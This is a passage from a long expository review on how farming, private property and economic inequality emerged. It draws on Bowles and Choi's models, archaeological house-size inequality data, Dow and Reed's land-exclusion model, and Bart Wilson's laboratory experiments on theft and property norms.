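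Group size matters even more. With no disputes, the probability of making the jump in a given period is about 1 in 200 for a group of five, about 3 in a billion for a group of twenty, and less than 1 in 10^35 for a group of a hundred. Bowles and Choi accept that chance deviations could take far too long in villages of perhaps a hundred families, such as those of southwest Asia. They suggest that villagers there may have agreed on new rules through discussion. That seems sensible, but it replaces the model's mechanism with one the model doesn't contain, in the region archaeologists have studied most.

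The results are just as sensitive to φ, which archaeologists can't determine by excavation. If φ is 2 instead of 1, the probability for ten people drops from 4 in 100,000 to about 1 in a billion. The calculation shows what makes a transition more or less likely, but it can't be used to date one.

### Four possible histories

A group now has two thresholds to pass. Enough people must respect possession for farming to pay, and enough must do so for respect itself to spread. Farming lowers the bar for the spread of property, because people dispute crops less. Which history follows depends on how many people stop sharing and on how contestable crops are. The illustrative numbers above give these outcomes for a group of ten:

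| Contestability of crops | People who stop sharing | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6 | Farming pays for a while, but respect for possession shrinks and the group returns to foraging |
| 0.1 | 8 | Some farm, disputes become rarer, and farming and property spread together |
| 0.25 | 9 | Property spreads among foragers, and once nearly everyone respects it they take up farming |
| 0.3 | 9 | Property spreads, but farming never pays |

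Bowles and Choi match each of these histories to archaeological or recorded cases. The Batek rice is a false start. They suggest that Ohalo II, a site in the Levant where settled foragers cultivated wild cereals 23,000 years ago, is another. Archaeologists have studied the area closely and found nothing comparable from the next eight thousand years. People in the Libyan Sahara also kept Barbary sheep for a short time and then stopped.

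Bowles and Choi's main example of property coming before farming is Abu Hureyra, a village on the Euphrates in present-day Syria. Gazelle herds passed nearby, so its foragers could live in one place and accumulate houses and other valuables. Bowles and Choi propose that the villagers first respected one another's claims to these things and later extended the same rule to crops and animals. At Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, people lived by fishing before lima beans and avocados became part of their diet. Individuals or families probably owned the nets and floats they fished with.

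Bowles and Choi cite Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Anatolia about 9,000 years ago, as evidence that farming and private property developed together. Households there kept farmed food in storerooms that were hard to reach, and displayed the results of the hunt in more public spaces. This suggests they had private property rules for crops and sharing rules for meat. But people in southwest Asia had domesticated wheat and barley some 2,500 years earlier, so the site can show that the two kinds of rule coexisted, but not much about how either began.

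Some groups developed property and never farmed. Before Europeans arrived, people in parts of California owned boats, fishing gear, stores of food and bead money. Foragers on the Baltic coast also had rich fishing grounds and valuable equipment, and for a long time they had little reason to take up farming.

When James Cook sailed past Cape York in 1770, he wondered why Australia had no farming economy. Large parts of the continent suit yams, sweet potatoes and other crops, and people in nearby New Guinea had farmed for about 7,000 years. Bowles and Choi reject the explanation that Australia lacked suitable species and couldn't get them from elsewhere, because Australians gathered many of the same plants that their neighbours cultivated and borrowed other technologies from farming peoples. They conclude that Australians didn't take up farming because they lacked private property. The argument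 is a good one, but it rules out only one alternative explanation. Supporting the conclusion would require evidence about Australian property rules that doesn't rely on the absence of farming.

A different kind of evidence comes from 870 small-scale societies that ethnographers described, mostly around the middle of the twentieth century. Of these, 23.1% got no more than 15% of their food from farming, 23.0% got at least 85% from it, and only 21.4% got between 35% and 65%. If people simply divided their time between foraging and farming according to which yielded more at the margin, most societies should do some of each. Bowles and Choi instead see the split as a sign of two stable conventions with an unstable region between them.

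The two ends hold more than twice as many societies as a middle band of the same total width, so the clustering is real. But more than half of the societies got between 15% and 85% of their food from farming, so mixed economies were common. *Let's go fishing*, a study of such economies, criticises the older view that everything between foraging and farming was a brief transitional stage. Bowles and Choi concede that societies have combined the two for many centuries. They also concede that a group could apply different rules to hunted and farmed food, but their model leaves that possibility out.

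### The 2013 simulation and its replication

Six years earlier, in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), Bowles and Choi had studied the same question with a computer simulation. Its agents lived in many separate groups. Each agent was a farmer or a forager and followed one of three strategies. Sharers always shared, Civics also punished agents who refused to, and Bourgeois respected possession of farmed food. Agents sometimes changed strategy or moved to another group, and groups could come into conflict. Farm yields varied with the climate, which Bowles and Choi reconstructed from Greenland ice in 20-year steps.

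In the simulations, farming and property tended to appear together, at about the time they do in the archaeological record. Bowles and Choi measured how often this happened by counting how many of 1,000 simulated populations had a majority of Bourgeois farmers. They describe it as unlikely, which fits the history, since very few foraging groups took up farming independently.

Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015), in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, rebuilt the simulation and drew 12 million random combinations of 11 parameters from ranges they considered realistic. Bowles and Choi had changed one parameter at a time and held the rest fixed, but nobody knows the correct values for prehistory, and this method can hide effects that appear only when two parameters change together. Gallagher and colleagues scored each run by how many people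 were farmers by 9,000 years ago and looked at what the successful runs had in common.

Property rights over farmed goods remained important, and so did group size. *Why we think the very first farmers were small groups*, an article for The Conversation, puts the best size at around four to six people. Based on the odds calculated above, this may be because a few deviations make a majority in such a small group. Farming could also emerge when it was less productive than foraging, although higher productivity helped.

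The successful groups were also conservative. Their members tried new strategies only rarely, though without some experimentation nothing would have changed. Packham (2015) explains in *Analyzing the parameters that made societies likely to adopt agriculture* that frequent experimentation raised the share of farmers only to about half, because people kept switching back and forth and no convention could settle. Mark Thomas, who co-wrote the replication, told The Christian Science Monitor for *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* that switching to a new way of getting food is very risky.

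In the replication, some parameters hardly affected the result, including the migration rate and the probability of conflict between groups. The weak effect of conflict gives little support to the idea that groups with property rights prevailed by beating their neighbours.

The contestability of foraged food also made little difference in the simulation. This result is more awkward for the 2019 model, in which settled life leads to property because it makes foragers' possessions harder to dispute. The two models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't contradict the later argument, but it doesn't support the step that argument relies on most.

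The replication is also only partly independent, because Gallagher and colleagues searched for parameter values that produce farming under Bowles and Choi's own rules. Their results show which assumptions farming depends on in that model. They can't show that early farmers lived in groups of five, and the villagers of Abu Hureyra clearly didn't live in groups that small.

### How much the archaeology can show

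Bowles and Choi acknowledge that evidence about property before writing existed is much harder to find than evidence about climate or crops, and that most of theirs comes from southwest Asia. KUNC's *Why humans took up farming* (2013) shows a granary in Jordan in which people stored wild grain before they farmed, and reports Bowles's view that such societies already recognised private property. The granary proves that people stored food, but not that they owned it privately, because a whole village might have filled it and drawn from it together.

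Bowles and Choi have also changed their minds about the order of events, partly because of new archaeological evidence. In 2002 they thought that new technology had led to private property, in 2013 that the two had evolved together, and by 2019 that property had probably come first. These changes suggest that models of this type can fit any of the three orders, and that archaeological evidence is needed to decide between them.

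According to the model, farming without a large productivity advantage shouldn't last in a group that shares its harvests. Early farmers who pooled everything for centuries would be strong evidence against the model.

Crops can be private even where land is shared, since a family can own the barley it grew on land that belongs to the village. Le Rossignol, Lowes and Montero (2026) find that communal rights over land have been more common across societies than private ones, especially where fields must lie fallow for a long time. Their explanation is close to Bowles and Choi's. A field that lies empty for years is hard to protect, so private rights over it are worth less.

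### Climate, population and conquest

*Institutional evolution in the holocene* argues that farming was impossible before about 11,500 years ago because the air held too little carbon dioxide and the weather was too dry and changeable. Bowles and Choi agree that the change in climate was necessary. But it happened all over the world, and very few groups responded by farming, so it can't be the whole explanation.

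The first domesticated crops appear after the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold period between 12,900 and 11,700 years ago, and outside southwest Asia they appear thousands of years later. These dates count against an older theory that people began farming because the climate got worse during the Younger Dryas. However, people may have cultivated wild plants for centuries before domesticating them, so Bowles and Choi do not entirely rule out that farming began in the last years of the cold.

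Population pressure is the most serious rival explanation. In the version in *Spread of the cycles*, foraging yields less per person as an area fills up, while farmers can keep clearing new land. Above a certain population density, some farming becomes worthwhile, and if the population falls, people can go back to foraging. This accounts for false starts and mixed economies without requiring any change in property rules.

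Bowles and Choi use evidence from burials to argue that population growth did not push people into farming. The ages of the dead indicate that populations in the Levant had been stable or shrinking for almost eight centuries before farming began there, and that they grew afterwards, when settled women could have children closer together. Bowles and Choi admit that a food shortage with some other cause could still have pushed people into farming. They also argue that if farming had simply been the better technology, many more groups would have adopted it once the weather allowed.

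*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* combines parts of both views. It also assumes that farming had no productivity advantage and treats it as a way to ease conflicts over who gets what. But here population growth or raiding brings people together in larger groups, where such conflicts are worse. Larger groups therefore make farming more likely, whereas in the replication smaller groups do. Better estimates of the size of the earliest farming communities would help decide between the two explanations.

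The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have proposed that powerful people forced foragers to settle and farm so that there would be a surplus to take. Bowles and Choi reply that no one had enough power to do this. The first states in southwest Asia appeared about 6,000 years after the first domesticated crops, and crops also came before states in every other region where farming began independently. Archaeologists have found no sign of an authority that could have forced an armed and mobile population to stay put. Supporters of the theory cite the monumental buildings of Göbekli Tepe in Anatolia, but the archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef dates farming in the area to at least 500 years before they were built. Early farming villages also had only modest differences in wealth.

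Conquest is a more plausible explanation for how farming spread than for how it began. Farmers had more children than foragers, lived in denser settlements and eventually had states and armies, and in much of the world they displaced or absorbed their neighbours. A group could end up farming this way without passing a threshold of its own. But the first farmers had none of these advantages over nearby foragers.

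## Early villages: how stored and inherited wealth became unequal

Between about 8500 and 6500 BCE, people in southwest Asia began tilling fields every year and moved into large villages where households kept their stores indoors. Bowles and Bogaard (2023), in *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies*, think these stores were private. Yet private stores did not quickly make some households much richer than others. Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, compared settlements from the 2,000 years before farming became common in a region with those from the 2,000 years after and found no marked rise in inequality.

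Wealth can become unequal because luck accumulates, because children inherit what their parents had, or because some people keep others off the best land. The first two require only that goods last and that people can securely keep what they have. Exclusion also requires land worth guarding and enough people to guard it.

### What house sizes show

Archaeologists usually estimate inequality in a settlement by calculating a Gini coefficient from the floor areas of houses occupied at about the same time. In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (2025), Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues did this for 1,173 sites with 47,019 residences. They dated each site relative to when farming became common nearby.

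| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Most of the increase came after the first 1,500 years. Some of it may reflect which places are in the sample, since 107 of the sites in the third row are in central Mexico and 157 of those in the fourth are in Britain. Inequality also didn't rise everywhere. In *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, the average is 0.210 for early prehistoric sites and 0.202 for late ones.

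House size is a rough stand-in for wealth. A big house may hold a big family, and its floor area does not measure the family's land or animals. Kohler and colleagues think house sizes probably understate wealth inequality, and some of their co-authors argue that house size follows income more closely than accumulated wealth.

Wealth that people give away also leaves no trace in their houses. In parts of New Guinea, leaders known as Big-men controlled more pigs and shell valuables than other people but gained prestige by giving them away. Kerig and colleagues compare early villages with six New Guinea gardening communities, whose average house-size Gini is 0.25. Early farmers may have had similar customs, or they may have used better harvests to work less instead of storing more, and archaeologists can rarely tell which.

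### How luck becomes lasting

Suppose hail ruins one family's barley while the neighbours have an excellent harvest. Whether this matters to their grandchildren depends on how much wealth passes from parents to children. Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, use a simple model. Let w be the logarithm of the parents' wealth, measured from the population average, and w′ the same for their children. Then

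w′ = βw + noise.

The noise is everything that happens to the children's household by chance, and β is the share of the parents' advantage or disadvantage that the children can expect to keep. In each generation, the variance of w is β² times the previous variance plus the variance of the noise. If β is below 1, it settles at

noise variance / (1 − β²).

The long-run variance is therefore 1.04 times the noise variance when β is 0.2, 1.56 times when it is 0.6 and 5.3 times when it is 0.9. If β were 1, the effects of good and bad luck would never fade and inequality would keep growing.

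Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues estimated β from 43 measures of wealth in 21 small-scale societies. They used every society they knew of that had suitable data researchers agreed to share, so the sample is not random. Embodied wealth includes body weight, strength, skills and number of surviving children. Relational wealth consists of social ties, such as food-sharing partners. Material wealth includes land, livestock and household goods. Horticulturalists in the table grow crops without ploughs and have land to spare.

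| | β, embodied | β, relational | β, material | β, weighted average | Gini, weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunter-gatherers | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Horticulturalists | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 0.07 | no data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Farmers | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Ethnographers judged how much each kind of wealth contributes to a household's well-being. They gave material wealth a weight of about 0.6 among herders and farmers, but only 0.15 among hunter-gatherers and 0.21 among horticulturalists. Among farmers, a child born into the richest tenth is about 11 times as likely to end up there as a child born into the poorest tenth. The ratio is above 20 among herders, and above 3 even among hunter-gatherers and horticulturalists, whose societies are more equal.

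Livestock has an average β of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for farmland and 0.17 for success in hunting. Animals keep their value for years and multiply, so owners of large herds can get richer faster than owners of small ones, as *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* points out. Theft can lower β if thieves target the largest herds, because it removes part of an inherited advantage.

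The horticulturalists are the closest match for early villagers, and they are hardly more unequal than hunter-gatherers, so growing crops is not enough to produce large inequality. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues suggest that ownership rights in land and livestock may be what matters.

Inheritance probably explains less of the difference in inequality than the table suggests. Nobody could measure the size of the shocks in these societies. If they were as large among herders as among hunter-gatherers, and the logarithm of wealth followed a bell curve, then by the equation above, raising β from 0.19 to 0.43 would raise the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to only about 0.27, compared with the 0.42 observed. Even the herders' β of 0.67 for material wealth would give only about 0.33. Either herders and farmers have much larger shocks, or something other than luck and inheritance also contributes to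 the inequality.

The process is also too fast to account for the delay after farming began. Starting from equality, the variance reaches 95% of its long-run level in three generations if β is 0.6, and in about 14 generations, or roughly 350 years, if β is 0.9. This fits a finding in *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* that a settlement's inequality was unrelated to how long people had already lived there. For inequality to rise after 1,500 years, something else must have changed, such as the size of the shocks, the value of β or the supply of land.

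### When land became scarce

*Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality* (Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) classifies an economy as labour-limited if extra workers are worth more to it than extra land, and as land-limited if extra land is worth more. The average house-size Gini is 0.239 at 734 labour-limited sites and 0.394 at 442 land-limited ones. The two groups overlap considerably, but the land-limited average is higher in every major region. Storage space, which is more directly connected with farming than house size is, also tends to be more unequal at land-limited sites.

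In Europe and Asia, ox-drawn ploughs helped create land-limited economies because they let one household work a much larger area. But Kerig and colleagues found no tendency for inequality to rise after ploughing became common. They suggest that the number of ox teams determined the size of farms, so farms tended to be equal as long as nobody was short of land.

Scarce land makes inheritance more important, because a son who inherits no land can't easily clear a new field. But scarcity doesn't determine how unequal a society becomes. Among settlements with scarce land in western and southern Asia, Europe and South America, those with collective government were more equal than those without it. This pattern doesn't appear in Mesoamerica or North America.

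### Insiders, outsiders and hired workers

Scarce land also gives its occupants a reason to keep others out. In *The economics of early inequality*, the economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed (2023) describe their model of how this alone produces inequality, without any differences in luck between households. In the model, a region contains sites of different quality, and moving between them takes no effort. The more people share a site, the less food each gets. Anyone can join a site until its population reaches a threshold, d, when the occupants, or insiders, are numerous enough to detect newcomers and drive them away. Outsiders believe this threat, so the insiders never have to carry it out.

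In this invented example, a fertile valley with n people yields 10 − 0.05n units of food per person, and a hillside with n people yields 8 − 0.1n. The threshold d is 50.

| People in the region | In the valley | On the hillside | Food per insider | Food per person for everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 48 | 4 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 60, including 10 hired workers | 40 | 7.6 | 4 |

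With 52 people, both the valley and the hillside are open, and people move until they would get equal food in either. At 70 people, the valley has closed. Its insiders don't hire anyone, because another worker would add only 5 units to the harvest and could get 6 on the hillside. With 100 people, the hillside yields only 4 units each, so the insiders hire workers at that wage until one more would add no more than 4. The valley produces 420 units, of which 40 go to the workers and 380 to the 50 insiders. At this stage, Dow and Reed call the insiders an elite and the hired workers commoners.

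The elite holds its land as a group and shares the proceeds equally. Its children inherit membership of the group rather than particular fields. Because the elite eats better, more of its children survive than the group has places for, so some become commoners in every generation.

In the model, a better climate or new technology raises harvests at first. More children then survive, and the population grows until average food per person falls back to the level where each adult just replaces herself. By then more of the good sites have closed and the people outside are crowded onto worse land, so technical progress makes commoners poorer in absolute terms. Exclusion also reduces the total harvest. In the last row of the table, moving one person from the hillside to the valley would add nearly 4 units to the valley's harvest and barely reduce the hillside's.

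The model predicts that elites appear late, on the best land, after a period in which some villages are better off than others but people within each village are equal. The evidence matches that order, but the model does not give dates because nobody has measured d. Bowles and Bogaard report that, counting from the first farmers, it took an average of 3,100 years for the first political elites to appear, including chiefs without a monopoly on force, and 4,800 years for the first states.

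A Gini coefficient calculated separately for each village would not show the middle stage. In the example with 70 people, it would be 0 both in the valley and on the hillside. The long period of equality that Kerig's team found within villages is therefore compatible with growing inequality between them. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* introduces methods for measuring both.

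Some of the best evidence for the middle stage comes from skeletons on Santa Rosa Island, off California. Signs of poor health became more common there between 2,200 and 1,000 years ago, and men became shorter, although chiefdoms emerged only about 1,300 years ago. Dow and Reed infer that people were losing access to good sites long before there were visible elites. Crowding and disease could have caused similar changes. However, signs of anaemia were also more common on neighbouring islands with poorer resources, although people could have moved between islands fairly easily.

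Among foragers in western North America who relied on plants or fish, larger groups were more likely to claim ownership of places with food. This was not true of hunters, whose food is harder to fence off. In a valley in Thailand, two early rises in inequality seem to have come from control of trade, and both faded. A third, lasting rise came with a drier climate, irrigated fields and a growing population.

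At Uxbenka, a Maya settlement in present-day Belize, the population grew from perhaps 40 to about 500 before signs of an elite appeared. But the archaeologists who studied it think people on the outskirts stayed because they didn't want to leave their relatives, which would mean access became unequal without force. Dow and Reed accept that none of their cases fully supports the model. A proper test would follow many sites in one region over time and compare the quality of the land with the health of the people living on it.

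### Bowles and Bogaard's objections

Bowles and Bogaard admire the precision of Dow and Reed's model, but they object that it assumes a group of size d will cooperate to keep intruders out, which is what most needs explaining. Driving off intruders is risky, and each insider would rather leave it to the others. The people in the model are entirely self-interested, and some of the groups contain a hundred or more. Expecting to meet again can sustain cooperation among a few selfish people, but it is much less likely to work in a large group where members make mistakes or can't see what everyone is doing. A property norm would help, because insiders would disapprove of members who failed to defend the land, but the model doesn't include one.

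Groups may also have been able to exclude outsiders much earlier than the model implies. They could refuse to share food with newcomers without having to patrol a boundary. At Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery on the Nile used between about 18,000 and 13,000 years ago, well over half of the people buried had died violently. A recent study attributes this to attacks between groups competing for territory as the climate changed. Dow and Reed already date exclusion to settled foragers, before farming, so the disagreement is mainly about whether mobile groups could exclude outsiders too.

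The model has a single outcome for each level of population and technology, so if a region lost half its people, closed sites should open again. Bowles and Bogaard prefer models with several stable conventions, in which an arrangement can persist for a long time and then change quickly. They also doubt that ordinary labour markets describe the first Mesopotamian cities, where many workers were in bondage, whereas commoners in the model can always leave for open land.

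The reviewers also object that household property plays almost no part in Dow and Reed's account, whereas farming depends on it in Bowles and Choi's theory. But the review says the two theories could both be right, since crops can be private even on shared land.

### Large settlements and the sources of inequality

In the house-size data, inequality rose mainly in places with several ranks of settlement, such as a town with villages around it. Settlements outside any such hierarchy stayed at a Gini of about 0.25 long after farming arrived. Within hierarchies, the top-ranked settlements had Ginis about 0.10 higher than the bottom-ranked ones, and the difference tended to grow over time.

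Dow and Reed's model would predict this if the top settlements had the best land, as Kohler and colleagues note. But trade, taxes and tribute could produce the same pattern. If the richest and the poorest households both moved to the towns, the Gini would rise there and fall in the villages, while the Gini for the whole region stayed the same. Size alone is also an unreliable guide to inequality. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* that inequality doesn't closely follow changes in how concentrated or productive a population is.

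Inequality tended to be higher where people rode horses and lower where they smelted iron. Iron tools may have helped poorer households produce more. Iron weapons were also cheaper than bronze ones, so rulers could arm far more people, who may then have been able to demand a larger share of the wealth.

If someone had once divided all the grain and animals in a region equally, the speed at which inequality returned would help separate the effects of luck, inheritance and exclusion. Where families pass on little, chance would restore the usual small differences within a generation. Where they pass on more (high β), inequality would take many generations to return to its old level. If insiders still held the valley, the gap between them and outsiders would return at the next harvest.

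No such experiment exists for prehistory, and the conditions that favour each source often occur together. Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, found that inequality among Pueblo farmers was higher where settlements lasted longer and when there was less unoccupied farmland. Families in lasting settlements have more to pass on, and people without fields have fewer places to go when free land is scarce.

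## Laboratory societies in which people can steal from each other

Economists can set up the same small society in a laboratory many times with different people and compare the results. Bart Wilson, an economist at Chapman University, has done this with several co-authors. Their participants, mostly students, gather or produce virtual goods and can take them from one another. There are no police or courts, and the researchers pay participants real money for what they hold at the end.

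### The village

*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) reports an experiment in a virtual village of eight people. *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson, 2015) explains how the village worked. Each person had a field and a house. In the first ten seconds of each period, red and blue items appeared in the field, and about a minute and a half later the items in each house turned into cash. Half the participants were better at producing red and half at producing blue. Someone working alone could earn 26 or 30 cents, but two people who specialised and traded could earn 80 and 90 cents.

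The instructions did not mention that a player could drag items into or out of other people's houses, so participants had to discover both giving and taking for themselves. They could talk freely in a public chat room but couldn't make threats or reveal their names. The software posted every taking there in red, so everyone knew who the thief was.

Thieves lost nothing by stealing and, unlike players in the Hawk-Dove game, did not risk a damaging fight. Anyone who left a neighbour's goods alone must either have been thinking about later periods or have believed that stealing was wrong.

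A victim could drag stolen items back until the period ended. Participants often hid goods where nobody would look. No one could take the goods once they had become cash, so a person could lose at most one period's work to theft.

The results varied widely. Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, refer to "rampant disorder" in these villages, yet some groups stopped stealing. According to Kimbrough and his co-authors, those groups organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Because this describes the successful groups after the fact, some of these features could be results of low theft as well as causes, since people learn more about trade when their goods aren't stolen.

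Persuasion didn't always work. In one session, three participants agreed to cooperate, but a fourth kept taking their goods. The three offered to provide whatever the fourth needed and appealed to their shared interest in money, but the fourth replied that it was only a game. Chapman University's news office watched a classroom version for *Steal or trade?* (2010). In the article, Wilson says the students were laughing in amazement at "the precariousness of a respect for property".

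In additional treatments, participants could protect their goods privately. On average this made outcomes worse, even though defence is supposed to make production more worthwhile. The option to protect goods may have given people an alternative to reaching an agreement.

The villagers started in pairs, which merged into groups of four and then into the full eight, so many had a trading partner before they met strangers. Kimbrough (2010), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, put all eight together from the start. In five of six sessions they developed a convention of "mutual taking", under which people could take anything from a field but nothing from a house. They traded by leaving their surplus in their own fields and taking what others had left in theirs, using the same mouse movement that counted as theft in other villages.

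Kimbrough had tried to predict the outcome with software agents that returned favours and gradually adjusted towards whatever paid better. The agents matched human behaviour when the program protected property, but they did not predict what people would do without that protection. They had no way of inventing the convention of mutual taking, but once Kimbrough made it available to them, they adopted it and matched the human results again.

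### Fighting over food

DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, studied a virtual world in which participants could not talk, so they could not make promises or accuse each other of theft. Ten participants moved avatars around a screen and gathered food worth cash. When two of them wanted the same food, each could injure the other's avatar, smile or leave.

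In the condition where food lay in patches, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win a contest. In the condition where food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and arriving first did not make an avatar more likely to win. This fits the theory of the Bourgeois strategy.

It is still only a tendency, and the first arrival may have had other advantages, as resident butterflies seem to. The avatars also had no stores to rob and competed only for food lying in the open, so the experiment is about who gets to claim a thing and doesn't address the return of stolen goods.

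*Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) tested the theory more directly by having people play the Hawk-Dove game. Possession helped them coordinate on the Bourgeois rule, but not on its reverse, under which owners give way. They coordinated best when the possessor had earned the asset. The game's payoffs explain neither result, so people seem to start with a preference for the Bourgeois rule and to care about merit as well as possession.

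### Whales

Whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries hunted beyond the reach of any court, and the legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that they developed rules to suit their prey. British whalers off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and rarely dive. Under their "fast-fish, loose-fish" rule, a whale belonged to a boat as long as it was attached to that boat's line, and anyone could take it if it escaped. American whalers hunted sperm whales, which are faster and can drag a boat under. Under their "iron holds the whale" rule, the first crew to harpoon a whale kept their claim as long as they kept chasing it, even without a line attached.

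Wilson and colleagues tested this with 144 students. Each student controlled a stick figure that threw lines at moving circles. The circles represented whales, though probably very few of the students knew this. A circle was worth a dollar and took five seconds to haul in, and during that time anyone nearby could throw a line at it too. If two people succeeded, each got a quarter of the circle and the other half was lost.

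A plain line cost 10 cents, and a coloured one cost 20 cents and worked no better, but it marked the circle with the thrower's colour. Under iron-holds-the-whale, the colour is evidence of a claim, but people following fast-fish, loose-fish have no reason to pay for it.

Students could not take a circle that someone else had already caught. Between hunts, they sold their catch and talked, and they could also give each other circles or money. Offenders could therefore have compensated their victims, but they seldom did. One group transferred about $28 out of takings of $100, and the three most orderly groups in the first experiment transferred nothing.

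The experiment's probabilities let us calculate how tempting it was to interfere. With easy prey, the first throw succeeds 75% of the time and a second throw at the same circle 90% of the time. A student who strikes a circle that another student is hauling in can expect about 29 cents after paying for the line. Waiting, and throwing only if the circle escapes, is worth about 21 cents even if no rival gets there first. Interfering costs the first student about 51 cents on that throw. The student who interferes gains much less than the other loses, but still gains. Unlike the Bourgeois rule, therefore, fast-fish, loose-fish isn't self-enforcing in a single encounter, and Wilson and colleagues accept that unruly members can destroy it.

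In the first experiment, six groups of six people hunted easy prey, and six more hunted prey that moved 50% faster and was a third as likely to be caught on the first throw. Each group began as three pairs, which merged halfway through. In a second experiment, 12 students at a time hunted easy prey in pairs. The software then put the three pairs that had interfered least into a "civil" group and the other three into a "rude" group. The table shows how often members of the groups struck a circle that someone else was already hauling in, averaged over six later periods.

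| | Groups | Interfering strikes per period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy prey, orderly | 3 | 1.8 |
| Easy prey, disorderly | 3 | 8.0 |
| Difficult prey | 6 | 4.3 |
| Easy prey, sorted as civil | 6 | 1.6 |
| Easy prey, sorted as rude | 6 | 4.9 |

The figure for difficult prey accounts for the extra throws needed to catch it. The unsorted groups either established a rule or descended into a free-for-all when prey was easy to catch, but all fell in between when it was difficult. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the type of prey affects whether order forms. But the evidence is thin, because there were only six groups of each kind and the typical amount of interference did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

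In each of the three orderly groups, someone proposed the fast-fish, loose-fish rule and others agreed. In one of these groups, a student called Green then kept interfering, and the rest agreed to "only steal from green". Green eventually reformed. Interfering with a circle is profitable anyway, so the students who punished Green may have gained from it, and this isn't third-party punishment in the strict sense. But some who joined in had not complained of any loss themselves, and they reproached Green for breaking the deal, so by that standard the group had a property norm.

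The lines are weaker evidence of a rule than the conversations are. Plain lines are ten cents cheaper, and most of the disorderly groups also preferred them, so people may have thrown them only to save money.

Iron-holds-the-whale never became the usual rule for difficult prey. All six groups that hunted such prey threw fewer lines consistent with that rule than with fast-fish, loose-fish. In the second experiment, the prey switched from easy to difficult for the last 13 periods. Interference rose in the civil groups on average, with a clear change in three of the six, and one student urged the others to "just keep to the old rules". But the groups did not start marking more of their prey. The switch weakened an existing rule without producing the new one that Ellickson's theory predicts. The American whalers had much longer to develop a rule than the half hour or so that the 13 periods took.

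The two rules did clash once in a civil group. Green marked a circle with a coloured line but lost it, and Teal caught it. Green said "that was mine" and asked for half. Teal replied that Green had lost it, and gave Green nothing. Wilson compares this with a lawsuit over a fox on Long Island. In 1805 the New York Supreme Court ruled in favour of the man who caught the fox, against the man who had been chasing it. Wilson thinks people agree more easily on rules that protect what they already hold, because losing something they have hurts more than losing something they only expected to get. He takes this point about loss from Adam Smith.

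### Do people bring the rules with them?

Everyone in these experiments had grown up with property. The instructions contained no word like "stealing", yet participants used the word immediately. Wilson counted 397 uses of "steal" and its other forms in 60 sessions with 480 people, about 50 times the rate in ordinary American English. The word would naturally be common in chat about a game of taking, but participants clearly already had the idea of theft. The village also gave each of them a house and a field, which suggests ownership before anyone speaks. Language models trained on human writing may likewise start with ideas about property.

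Wilson accepts that he has not recreated the origin of property. He replies that groups under the same rules still turn out differently, and that the complete record of what they did and said can help explain why. He also points to the whaling experiment, set on the open sea, where nobody starts with a house or a field but people still complain about stealing.

A shared upbringing isn't enough to produce order, since three of the groups hunting easy prey were orderly and three were not. But individuals may bring different standards from home, and a group could fail because it includes one person who doesn't care. The contrast between civil and rude groups doesn't settle whether this is the explanation, because the software sorted pairs by how they had behaved after seven periods together. Some civil students may have been considerate, and others may have found a partner with whom cooperation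 worked.

*Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, by Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, provides evidence that norms can also change inside the laboratory. The experimenters gave participants in three separate villages a history with or without enforced property, then opened up long-distance trade. Participants with a history of no enforcement found it harder to build the relationships that this trade required. Because the experimenters set the histories, upbringing alone cannot explain the difference.

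In *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023), the economist Joy Buchanan describes another experiment, with Wilson, on inventions that people could copy. Participants who had never had protection from copying did not call it theft. The only person who explicitly objected had been protected earlier in the session and then lost that protection. One complaint is very little evidence, but it too suggests that people can come to expect ownership within an hour or two.

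In their newest experiment, which Buchanan summarises in *Summary of You Wouldn’t Steal a Car* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026), participants could take "seeds" and "discs" from each other. An owner lost any seed that was taken, but kept a disc when someone took a copy. Participants called taking seeds stealing and often told each other to stop. Nobody asked anyone to stop copying discs, and one participant reasoned that "disks cant be stolen so everyone take copies".

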